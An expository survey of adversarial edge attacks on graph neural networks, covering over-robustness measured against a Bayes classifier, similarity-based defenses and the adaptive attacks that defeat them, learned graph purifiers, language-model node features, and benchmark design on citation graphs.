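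Testing this requires graphs in which a node's most probable class is known for any set of links. The graphs came from a contextual stochastic block model, a simple random process with two equally likely classes. Each node gets 21 features from a normal distribution whose center depends on its class. The two centers are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative. Two nodes of the same class are linked with a probability of 0.63 percent, and two nodes of different classes with a probability of 0.15 percent. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each node has about four links on average, roughly four-fifths of them within its class, which is similar to Cora.

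Because the process is known, the best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, is known too. It uses the classes of all existing nodes to compute the most probable class for a new one. Each link to a node of a given class multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. Features aside, a node with two links to class 1 has odds of about 17.6 to 1 in favor of class 1. Replacing both neighbors with nodes of class 2, which takes four flips, reverses the odds. If the original neighbors are kept, adding two class-2 neighbors makes the odds even, and adding a third makes class 2 more likely.

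Deleting a same-class link changes the odds by the same factor as adding a link to the other class, so an attacker has no reason to prefer additions against this classifier. The features also count, on average as much as about a third of a link at K = 1 and about three links at K = 3.

Gosch and colleagues added links from each new node to nodes of the other class and checked whether the new node's most probable class changed. The last three columns give the percentage of new nodes whose most probable class changed.

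| K | Best accuracy, features only (%) | Best accuracy with links (%) | 1 link added | 4 links added | Own links + 2 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 73.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 66.6 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 47.0 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 25.7 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The last column uses Nettack's budget. At K = 1, using all of it can change the right answer for almost every node. Many attacks succeed before the budget runs out, however, so not every successful attack within it is spurious. If a model changes its prediction after one flip, and the most probable class would change only after three, the error is genuine. A per-node limit helps but doesn't remove the problem, since even one added link changes the right answer for about a tenth of the nodes when the features carry little information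 about the class.

### Robustness past the point of change

Gosch and colleagues use the term over-robustness for the opposite error, in which the most probable class has changed but the model keeps its old prediction. To measure it, they count how many flips a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of links, and average over the test nodes. They then repeat the calculation, but stop counting at each node once the most probable class changes. Over-robustness is the fraction by which the second average falls below the first. For example, if a model keeps its prediction through four flips at a node but the most probable class stays the same through only three, a quarter of the model's apparent robustness at that node is over-robustness.

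Over-robustness made up 30.3 percent of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack, with K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the target node's number of links. The attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are closest to the target's. These links barely affect the GCN, which uses the neighbors' features but not their labels, while they change the answer of the Bayes classifier, which uses the labels. Under Nettack, which chooses links that harm the GCN, the share was 11.4 percent.

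Supplying the missing labels reduces over-robustness. When Gosch and colleagues combined the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, over-robustness under the weak attack fell from 30.3 to 20.9 percent with no loss of test accuracy.

The finding is a problem for studies of defenses, because the usual measure of robustness gives a perfect score to a model that ignores links. At K = 0.1, where the features are almost useless, 43 percent of such a model's robustness to the weak attack was over-robustness. The usual rankings of models still held when the attack was strong, but could change considerably when it was weak. Gosch and colleagues also prove that robustness and accuracy needn't conflict when a model classifies a newly added node, since the Bayes classifier makes neither kind of robustness error. The proof doesn't show that a GNN can learn to imitate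 that classifier.

### Carrying the result to real graphs

Nobody has a Bayes classifier for Cora-ML, so Gosch and colleagues couldn't measure over-robustness there directly. Instead, they used a version of the weak attack to count how many links to a single wrong class could be added to a node without changing the GCN's prediction. For nodes with one link, the median was more than ten. In the synthetic graphs where links mattered to the right answer, that answer changed, on average, after no more flips than the node had links. They conjecture that the most stable quarter of the GCN's predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust, and that the GCN's vulnerability to attacks comes from the least stable quarter.

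This is suggestive, but Cora-ML has seven classes and thousands of word features, and a paper's words may be enough to identify its topic whatever it cites. The objection matters most where links provide much of the evidence for a node's class. On Pubmed, a neural network that ignored links came within a point of the GCN's accuracy when half the nodes had labels, so a few false links should seldom change the right answer there.

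The Bayes classifier also treats every link as genuine. If someone adds four false citations to the record of a paper on neural networks, the paper is still about neural networks, and a fraudster who fakes connections to good customers is still a fraudster. The correct label stays the same in both cases, so a model is right to keep its prediction. Gosch and colleagues consider a different case, in which an attacker takes over an honest user's account and tries to use it for malicious activity without detection. The new links then reflect a real change, and a model that still classifies the account as honest is wrong.

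Semantic change is an even less plausible explanation for Metattack's results. The weights a GCN learned from a poisoned graph still performed poorly on the clean graph, which had all its original links, so the right answers could not have changed.

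## Defenses that distrust dissimilar edges, and attacks that adapt to them

Harmful edges usually join nodes with dissimilar features, and a defender who has the feature matrix can check every edge for this. Many defenses delete such edges or give them less weight. These defenses work well against attacks designed for an ordinary GCN, but lose much of their effect when the attacker knows about the defense and chooses different edges.

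### Deleting edges between papers that share no words

The simplest of these defenses is Jaccard-GCN, which comes from Wu and colleagues. It computes the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes at the ends of each edge, deletes every edge at or below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. For two binary feature vectors x and y, the similarity is

J(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ + Σ yᵢ − Σ xᵢyᵢ).

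In this example, the vocabulary has eight words: neural, network, training, perceptron, genetic, algorithm, population and results. Paper P contains "neural", "network", "training" and "results", so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Paper Q contains "network", "training" and "perceptron", so its vector is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Two words appear in both papers and five appear in at least one, so J = 2/5 = 0.4. The table shows what a filter with a threshold of zero does to four of P's links. P, Q and R are about neural networks, while S and T are about genetic algorithms.

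| Linked paper | Its words | Who made the link | J | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q | network, training, perceptron | P's author | 0.40 | Keeps |
| R | perceptron, algorithm | P's author | 0 | Deletes |
| S | genetic, population | Attacker | 0 | Deletes |
| T | genetic, algorithm, population, results | Attacker | 0.14 | Keeps |

The filter deletes the genuine link to R because the two papers describe the same topic in different words. It keeps the attacker's link to T because both papers contain the word "results". A threshold of 0.15 would delete that link, but it would also delete genuine ones, such as the link with a similarity of 0.113 in Wu and colleagues' example. The filter also can't restore genuine links that an attacker has deleted.

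Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, measured the filter's benefits and drawbacks in an evasion test. They ran PR-BCD, the block-sampling attack, against an ordinary GCN and reused the attacked graph to test the filter. The attack budget was 25 percent of half the test nodes' total degree.

| Graph | Clean, GCN (%) | Clean, filtered (%) | Attacked, GCN (%) | Attacked, filtered (%) |
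| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 71.5 | 69.8 | 40.0 | 50.4 |
| Pubmed | 75.1 | 74.3 | 37.1 | 46.4 |
| OGB-arXiv | 70.8 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 43.9 |

The filter recovered about 10 points on the two smaller graphs, less than a third of the points lost to the attack. On OGB-arXiv, it lowered the score by 3.2 points without an attack and raised it by only 0.8 under attack.

### Reweighting edges and learning a cleaner graph

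GNNGuard compares linked nodes at every layer, using their current representations as well as their original features. In the developers' code, as Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues describe it in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, each layer computes the cosine similarity of every linked pair and removes edges that score below 0.1. It divides each remaining similarity by the node's total and gives the node's link to itself a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbors left. It then exponentiates these weights, blends them with the previous layer's weights, and uses the result in place of the 1s in the adjacency matrix.

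Suppose a node has three neighbors with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. GNNGuard drops the neighbor at 0.05 and gives the other two shares of 0.67 and 0.33. It then exponentiates these shares to get weights of 1.95 and 1.40, so the neighbor that is half as similar still has 72 percent of the other's weight. With more neighbors, the shares are smaller and the final weights are even closer together. In this version of GNNGuard, the cutoff therefore hinders an attacker more than the reweighting does.

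Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix S while it trains a GCN on it. S starts as a copy of the given matrix A, and its entries can take any value between 0 and 1. Pro-GNN adjusts S to reduce

ℓ_train + β₁ Σᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)² + (β₂/2) Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖².

The β₁ term keeps S close to the given graph, and the β₂ term penalizes edges between nodes with different features. After each adjustment, Pro-GNN shrinks the singular values of S, which measure the strength of the patterns that make up the matrix. This removes weak patterns and keeps strong ones, such as large communities. Pro-GNN then subtracts a small amount from every entry, which removes the weakest edges.

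The effect on an edge depends heavily on the settings. If only the β₁ and β₂ terms mattered and link counts stayed fixed, an existing edge would end with a weight of 1 − β₂D/(4β₁), where D is the squared distance in the last term. Two papers that each have four links and 20 words, with no words in common, have D = 10. With the developers' settings for Cora-ML, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.001, the edge between them would have a weight of 0.9975. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned Pro-GNN to be as robust as possible, they raised β₂ to 0.1, which would lower the weight to 0.75. If the papers shared 10 of their 20 words, the weight at this higher β₂ would be 0.875.

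### Ignoring neighbors that are too far away

RUNG, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes how the model combines neighbors, as the median-based models do. A network that ignores links first computes a representation fᵢ⁰ for each node. RUNG then looks for new representations that stay close to these and differ little between linked nodes:

minimize Σ_edges ρ(yᵢⱼ) + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − fᵢ⁰‖², with yᵢⱼ = ‖fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ‖.

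The penalty ρ determines how hard an edge pulls its two nodes together, given the distance y between them. With ρ(y) = y², the pull grows with distance, so the most extreme neighbors have the most influence, as in an ordinary average. With ρ(y) = y, every neighbor pulls equally hard, but many added edges can still move the node a long way. RUNG uses the minimax concave penalty, ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ), which stops rising once y reaches γ. Its pull is 1 − y/γ for neighbors closer than γ and zero for the rest. The table compares the three penalties for γ = 2.

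| Difference y | Pull with y² | Pull with y | Pull in RUNG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

RUNG recomputes the differences at each layer. An attacker can influence the target only by finding neighbors that favor another class but lie within γ of it. Hou and colleagues tested RUNG with adaptive evasion attacks and found it more robust than earlier defenses.

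### Why a borrowed attack makes a defense look strong

Most developers of earlier defenses tested them with edge flips that Nettack or Metattack had chosen to mislead a linear GCN. A defended model's worst-case accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any graph within the attack budget. Each attack produces only one of those graphs, chosen to harm a different model, so the measured accuracy can't be lower than the worst case and may be far higher.

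The averaging example from earlier shows how large the gap between apparent and actual robustness can be. The target and its three neighbors all have the value +1. Suppose the attacker can add papers with the value −2 that share no words with the target, or papers with the value −1.5 that share one word. Against an undefended model, the attacker adds two papers at −2, and the average falls to zero. A Jaccard filter deletes such edges, however many the attacker adds, so the target looks completely safe. But an attacker who knows about the filter can add three papers at −1.5, whose edges the filter keeps, and bring the average down to −0.07 with only one more flip than the undefended model required.

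### Seven defenses under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defenses and chose seven popular ones that covered most of the main approaches. They chose them before running any experiments, so they couldn't pick the weakest. They then attacked each defense with full knowledge of its method and weights.

| Defense | Method | How the attack adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with no shared features | Considered only edges that survive the filter |
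| SVD-GCN | Keeps the 50 strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix | Favored edges that those patterns preserve |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a cleaned graph | Attacked several copies trained from different random starts |
| GNNGuard | Reweights edges by similarity at each layer | Computed gradients even for edges below the cutoff |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as normal distributions and discounts uncertain features | Needed almost no changes |
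| GRAND | Trains for consistent predictions when random nodes lose their features | Fixed the randomness and started from flips that had fooled Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Discounts neighbors far from the median | Measured distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge had a gradient |

The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days. Gradients are nearly useless against SVD-GCN because a small change to the graph can erratically alter the patterns it computes. The attackers replaced that computation with a simple weight for each possible edge, which estimates how much of the edge the filter would let through. Their attack linked nodes that already had very many links, and the defense turned out to have made the model much easier to attack. On Cora-ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 9 percent in an evasion attack on 5 percent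 of the edges, and to 24 percent in a poisoning attack on 2.5 percent.

Mujkanovic and colleagues used small versions of two citation networks, Cora-ML with 5,069 edges and Citeseer with 3,668. They trained on 10 percent of the nodes and repeated each experiment on five random splits. Global attacks could change up to 15 percent of the edges. For targeted attacks, they chose 120 nodes per split, each with between 1 and 25 links, and allowed up to twice as many edge flips as the target had links. They tested evasion and poisoning for both global and targeted attacks. They also tuned the GCN and most of the defenses for robustness, so that a defense couldn't outperform the GCN merely because the GCN was poorly tuned.

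For each model, they plotted accuracy against the attack budget, using the most damaging attack at each budget. They summarized the curve for global attacks by the area between it and the accuracy of a network that ignores links, up to the budget where the two meet. Beyond that budget, a defender would do better to discard the graph. They scaled this area so that 0 percent matches the network that ignores links and 100 percent means perfect accuracy. For targeted attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

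Switching from borrowed to adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40 percent on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85 percent of cases. Almost half of the defenses did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML, so success on one citation network is poor evidence of success on another.

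The attacks also differed by defense. Against GNNGuard, they linked nodes with very similar features, and those nodes shared a class more often than the pairs linked in attacks on a GCN. GNNGuard therefore forces the attacker to give up some of the most harmful edges. But attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC also relied more on deleting edges, which a filter for suspicious edges can't undo. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested each model against its own custom attack and the attacks designed for the other models, the custom attack did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases.

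One objection is that few real attackers know a model's weights and its defense. An outsider may have to reuse edge flips computed against another model, so results from these transferred attacks still have some practical value. But those results apply only to attackers who don't adapt, and an attacker needs little more than a list of each node's words to avoid a Jaccard filter. The comparison with the GCN may also make the defenses look stronger than they are. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, whereas this was the first serious attempt to break these seven defenses, and a later attack may do better.

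An attack can show that a model fails, but showing that it is safe requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no set of flips within the budget can change a given prediction. Suppose that a model classifies 100 nodes correctly. With a budget of three flips, a certificate covers 40 of them, and the best known attack changes the predictions for 35 of the others. Between 40 and 65 nodes would then survive every possible attack within that budget. The remaining 25 are undecided because they may be safe even though the certificate doesn't cover them, or a better attack might break them.

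### Purifiers that learn to recognize added edges

Newer defenses train a separate model, called a purifier, to repair the graph before the GNN classifies it. Lee and Park built one called GPR-GAE. To train it, they corrupt a clean graph by adding 1.5 times as many random edges as it already has. They then delete a fifth of all the edges and vary the weights of the rest. GPR-GAE learns to tell the original edges from the added ones without class labels.

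GPR-GAE describes each node with eight vectors, which combine the features of nodes up to seven links away in different proportions. The weight for a given distance can be negative, so one vector might emphasize nodes two links away and subtract the node's own features. This preserves differences that ordinary averaging would blur. From the vectors at both ends of an edge, it estimates the probability that the edge is genuine and uses that as the edge's new weight. It repeats this up to five times, each time starting from the latest weights.

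Lee and Park tested it with adaptive evasion attacks in an inductive setting, where the test nodes are absent during training. The table gives accuracy on Cora. The first four columns of results use PR-BCD, and the last uses LR-BCD, which also limits the edge flips at each node. GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give neighbors at each distance, was trained here on attacked graphs.

| Model | Clean (%) | 10% budget (%) | 25% budget (%) | 50% budget (%) | 50% budget, LR-BCD (%) |
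| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 59.1 |
| GPRGNN, trained on attacks | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 | 62.8 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 72.5 |

The purifier more than doubled the GCN's accuracy at the largest budget, without lowering its accuracy on the clean graph. This gain is much larger than any in the 2022 study, but it comes from tests against two closely related attacks.

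The theory behind the repeated steps also gives limited assurance against attacks. Lee and Park prove that the process converges if each step brings any two versions of a graph closer together. On Cora, they found that one step shrank the difference between graphs with random added edges to at most 40 percent of its previous size. If an attacker's edges behaved the same way, five steps would leave only about 1 percent of the difference between the clean and attacked graphs, and accuracy would hardly change. Accuracy fell by 18 points, so edges chosen by an attacker must behave differently from random ones.

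The second purifier, ProGAP, comes from *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* by Xue, Li and colleagues. They train a detector once on a large graph they have attacked with PGD, then reuse it on other graphs. The detector combines the cosine similarity of two nodes' features with a score from a GCN that has learned to recognize added edges. To adapt it to a new graph, they learn two short vectors, called prompts. They add one to the features of nodes that have few links or whose neighbors mostly have few links, and the other to the features of nodes in regions where neighbors have dissimilar features. ProGAP then deletes the edges that the detector scores as suspicious.

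Feature similarity alone accounts for little of ProGAP's success. After Metattack had changed 25 percent of Cora's edges, a GCN with ProGAP reached 77.4 percent accuracy. It reached 62.8 percent when ProGAP used cosine similarity alone, without the GCN-based score.

Xue and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, and they report evasion and poisoning separately. The table gives accuracy after each.

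| Model | Cora, evasion (%) | Cora, poisoning (%) | Citeseer, evasion (%) | Citeseer, poisoning (%) | Cora-ML, evasion (%) | Cora-ML, poisoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 59.0 | 59.7 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| SVD-GCN | 56.8 | 56.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| GNNGuard | 61.5 | 62.1 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.2 | 63.7 | 52.9 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 70.4 |
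| ProGAP | 71.5 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

ProGAP beats the next best model by 5 to 13 points in every column, but the SVD-GCN results cast doubt on how well the attacks adapted. SVD-GCN matches the plain GCN on Cora-ML here, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced it to 9 percent with an attack designed around its weakness. If the attacks missed that known weakness, they may well have missed an unknown one in ProGAP. On Pubmed, the attack lowers the undefended GCN only from 84.0 to 82.4 percent in the evasion test, so ProGAP's 84.0 percent there is weak evidence of its robustness.

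Evidence on poisoning is more limited for GPR-GAE, which is meant to learn from a clean graph. If the training graph already contains the attacker's edges, the purifier may learn to keep them. In Xue and colleagues' non-adaptive tests on Cora, GPR-GAE's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when Metattack changed 25 percent of the edges. However, its accuracy before the attack was only 66.1 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for ProGAP.

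### Features from language models

A defender can also make the GNN less dependent on its links by giving it better features. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) replaced simple word features with vectors that language models computed from each node's text. They combined eight ways of producing these vectors with three GNNs and trained all 24 models on poisoned graphs. Nettack, SGA and NAG-R, which also searches a local subgraph, targeted individual nodes. Metattack, DICE and PGA, which concentrates its budget on vulnerable nodes, aimed to lower accuracy over the whole test set.

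The next table shows a GCN's accuracy with simple word features and with vectors from E5-Large, a language model with 300 million parameters. Nettack made five flips per target, and Metattack changed 20 percent of the edges. The accuracies before the attacks are calculated from the relative drops that Ma and colleagues report. Products is a sample of the Amazon network, and Arxiv-23 is a sample of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

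| Attack | Graph | Words, before (%) | Words, after (%) | E5-Large, before (%) | E5-Large, after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nettack | Cora | 85.5 | 58.2 | 87.3 | 62.9 |
| Nettack | Pubmed | 89.5 | 70.9 | 91.1 | 83.3 |
| Nettack | Products | 84.7 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 85.8 |
| Nettack | Arxiv-23 | 68.5 | 56.4 | 77.8 | 67.5 |
| Metattack | Cora | 81.0 | 74.6 | 84.4 | 80.6 |
| Metattack | Pubmed | 86.2 | 74.1 | 93.1 | 84.7 |
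| Metattack | Products | 65.9 | 63.8 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Metattack | Arxiv-23 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 70.0 |

The GCN with language-model features is more accurate after every attack, but part of that lead existed before the attacks. On Products, it leads by about 19 points both before and after Metattack, so the better features raised accuracy without making the model much more robust. The clearest gain in robustness is on Pubmed, where Nettack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 18.6 points with word features and by 7.8 with E5-Large. On Cora, Nettack still lowered the E5-Large version's accuracy by 24 points.

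Language models may have seen the older datasets, including their labels, during training. Ma and colleagues included Arxiv-23 because it is newer than many of the models they tested. They also deliberately trained E5-Large on varying amounts of the test data. This raised its accuracy under attack but left the relative drop in accuracy about the same, so leaked labels probably don't explain the gain in robustness.

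The attacks were fairly mild. Nettack's targets all had more than 10 links, so five flips were less than half of a target's links. The original experiments allowed more flips than the target had links. On Cora, Metattack lowered the accuracy of the GCN with word features by 6.4 points after changing 20 percent of the edges, about the same drop that Yoon and colleagues found after changing 5 percent. All six attacks were gray-box, so none could choose neighbors whose language-model vectors would do the most harm. An attacker who computed those vectors from the same public text could look for such neighbors directly.

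## How attacks are measured and compared on benchmark graphs

Nettack had a much smaller budget in the tests of language-model features than in its original experiments, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Published experiments also differ in the version of the graph, the number of labeled nodes, the tuning of the victim model and the choice of targets, and each of these can change which attack looks strongest.

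### The usual graphs and their versions

Most experiments use the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and many add Polblogs, a network of political blogs. The usual large graph is OGB-arXiv, which contains computer science papers sorted into 40 topics. The table lists several versions of the smaller graphs. The average number of links per node is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, because each edge links two nodes.

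| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average links per node | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,069 | 3.7 | 7 |
| grb-cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Cora-ML, largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 3,668 | 2.2 | 6 |
| grb-citeseer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Citeseer, largest component | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 4.5 | 3 |
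| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | 2 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.8 | 40 |

The figures for Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and OGB-arXiv come from Ngo and colleagues. Those for Cora-ML, Polblogs and the smaller Citeseer come from Zügner and colleagues, who kept only the largest connected component, the biggest group of nodes that can all reach one another along links. The graphs whose names begin with "grb" belong to a benchmark that Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) built from cleaned-up data in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*.

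The two versions of Citeseer without the prefix can't come from the same data, because the largest component has more edges than the supposedly full graph. The edge counts for Cora and Citeseer in Ngo and colleagues' table also match the small versions used in the 2022 study of adaptive attacks, so the table may combine the node counts of the full graphs with the edge counts of their largest components. If so, the true averages are about 4.1 links per node on Cora and 3.5 on Citeseer.

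These differences affect attacks because a model is easier to mislead about a node with few links. The full graph can include isolated nodes, which have no real neighbors to outweigh a false one. Keeping only the largest connected component removes these nodes from the experiment.

The features also differ. The usual Cora has about 1,433 entries per paper, each recording whether a particular word occurs. Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate papers and replaced the words with 302 continuous numbers, partly to stop label information from leaking into the features. For Citeseer they used 768 numbers from BERT, a language model. A Jaccard filter, which counts shared words, doesn't work on such features without modification, so its results on Cora don't apply to grb-cora.

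### Accuracy over the whole graph and errors at chosen nodes

Researchers usually score a global attack by the victim model's accuracy on all test nodes, and a targeted attack by the misclassification rate, which is the share of chosen target nodes that the victim gets wrong. Although both are percentages of nodes, one cannot be calculated from the other.

In a global attack, all the nodes share one budget and all the flips are in the graph together. In a targeted test, each target has its own budget, and the experimenter restores the clean graph before attacking the next one. If an attack fools a third of its targets with one flip each, that doesn't show how many it would fool if all the flips were made together, because the flips would interfere with one another. On Cora, Ngo and colleagues keep 80 percent of the nodes for testing, or about 2,166, so one flip for each would equal 43 percent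 of the graph's edges.

Test accuracy includes nodes that the model already gets wrong on the clean graph, whereas targeted tests usually start with nodes that some model has classified correctly. The targets aren't a random sample. With the same attack and model, an experimenter who picks many nodes close to the decision boundary will report a higher misclassification rate than one who picks nodes the model classifies confidently.

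Global budgets set at the same percentage of edges can allow different numbers of flips per node. A 5 percent budget allows 183 edge flips on Citeseer, which has 3,327 nodes, and 835 on Polblogs, which has 1,222. That is 0.06 flips per node on Citeseer and 0.68 on Polblogs, although Polblogs nodes also have more original edges to outweigh the changes.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng and colleagues published their benchmark to set common rules, because researchers were testing attacks and defenses under different and often unrealistic ones. Every attack in the benchmark is an inductive evasion attack, meaning that the victim model trains on a clean graph without the test nodes and is attacked afterwards. The attacker sees the whole graph and all labels except those of the test nodes. It doesn't know the model or its defense but may query the model a limited number of times. For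 attacks on existing edges, the budget is a share of all edges in the graph. A separate set of tests lets the attacker inject new nodes.

The benchmark includes five graphs, which range in size from grb-cora, with 2,680 nodes, to grb-aminer, a citation network with 659,574. Zheng and colleagues rank each graph's nodes by their number of links and discard the lowest and highest 5 percent. They divide the rest into three equal groups and draw test nodes from each, labeling the sets easy, medium and hard to attack as the number of links increases. The labels are relative to each graph. The hard nodes in grb-cora average 5.2 links, while the easy ones in the benchmark's version of Reddit average 29.2.

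One score for ranking defenses is a weighted average of a model's accuracies under several attacks. The accuracies are sorted from lowest to highest, and the i-th gets a weight proportional to 1/i². If a model keeps 50, 60 and 70 percent accuracy under three attacks, the weights are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, and the score is 53.5, compared with 60 for a plain average. The weighting brings the score closer to the lowest measured accuracy. Adding a stronger attack lowers the score, so two scores are comparable only if they cover the same attacks.

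The full leaderboard in the paper covers node injection on grb-aminer rather than edge rewiring, but it also includes accuracies without an attack, so it can be used to compare nodes with few and many links. Averaged over ten models, the strongest attack lowered accuracy from 59.1 to 52.4 percent on the "easy" nodes, which have few links, and from 73.7 to 73.2 percent on the "hard" nodes, which have many. Nodes with few links were therefore harder to classify even without an attack, and they also lost more accuracy under attack.

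The benchmark has a large gap in its coverage of edge rewiring. Its seven attacks on existing graphs include DICE and FGA but not Nettack or Metattack. Its PGD attack changes edges at random and then optimizes the features of the target nodes, while the PGD of Xu and colleagues optimizes the edges themselves, so results listed under "PGD" can refer to different attacks.

Ngo and colleagues list three further omissions: targeted attacks, poisoning, and separating homophilous from heterophilous graphs. Zheng and colleagues left out poisoning deliberately because they consider attacks on deployed models the most common real case. Their rules therefore exclude most of the experiments that made Nettack and Metattack well known.

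### The design of the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues benchmark seven targeted attacks: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and their own baseline, L1D-RND. They test these on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, OGB-arXiv and two heterophilous graphs, against four undefended victim models and nine defended ones.

For the five smaller graphs, the procedure is:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing. Do this five times.
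2. For each split, train the victim with many combinations of settings and keep the one that does best on the clean validation nodes. Tune the attacks' surrogates in the same way.
3. Train the chosen victim and select 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
4. Attack each target separately with a budget of one to five flips, and check whether the victim's prediction is now wrong.
5. Retrain the victim on the altered graph and check again, which gives the poisoning result.
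6. Repeat the training and attacks three times for each split.

Each reported rate summarizes 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 attacks. The 50 targets are the ten nodes with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest classification margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. Zügner and colleagues had no rule for including well-connected nodes.

The benchmark involved 453,461 training runs. Tuning used 354,501 of them, partly because a GCN has 2,187 combinations of settings for each split. The other 98,960 evaluated attacks. The large total makes it less likely that a badly tuned victim distorted the results, but it isn't the number of experiments supporting each conclusion.

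When Ngo and colleagues compared tuned victim models with fixed ones, misclassification rates changed by 5.2 percentage points on average, with individual changes ranging from a 16.4-point drop to a 19.1-point rise. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on Pubmed. The tuning used only clean accuracy, so there was no reason for it to favor robust models.

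The poisoning rates can include errors the attack didn't cause, because retraining alone can change the prediction for a borderline node. Ten of the 50 targets are the ones closest to the boundary. The GCN in the 2018 experiments got 10 percent of its Cora-ML targets wrong without any attack. Retraining the victim on the clean graph would measure this noise, but the 2026 tables for undefended models don't include that test.

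### How the ranking changes with the budget and the victim

On Cora, with one edge flip per target against a GCN with fixed weights, the misclassification rate was 32.13 percent for PR-BCD, 29.60 percent for Nettack and 13.20 percent for L1D-RND. The other four attacks had rates between 26 and 30 percent.

PR-BCD's lead over Nettack is too small to settle which is stronger. The standard deviations over the 15 runs were 3.5 points for PR-BCD and 5.2 for Nettack. The lead would be about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, but they aren't fully independent because each split was used for three runs. After retraining, Nettack was slightly ahead, at 33.5 percent against 32.8. Nettack's lead over L1D-RND is about nine standard errors, so the optimized attack clearly beats the simple rule here.

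The next table gives the misclassification rates, in percent, on Cora for four attacks on the undefended victims with fixed weights. GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE each combine neighbors with a single operation, such as a sum or an average, while PNA uses several at once.

| Victim | Flips | PR-BCD | Nettack | FGA | L1D-RND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 1 | 32.1 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 13.2 |
| GCN | 2 | 53.9 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 22.5 |
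| GIN | 1 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| GIN | 2 | 40.5 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 1 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 15.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 2 | 35.5 | 41.9 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| PNA | 1 | 26.8 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 33.2 |
| PNA | 2 | 43.1 | 49.9 | 40.4 | 41.6 |

With one flip, PR-BCD is the strongest attack against three of the four victims. With two, it is the strongest only against the GCN, and Nettack is the strongest against the others. PR-BCD chose its flips on a GCN surrogate for every victim, which gave it an advantage when the victim was also a GCN. Across Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, PR-BCD was the strongest attack in 4 of 12 evasion comparisons with one flip, and Nettack was the strongest in 36 of 48 with two to five flips.

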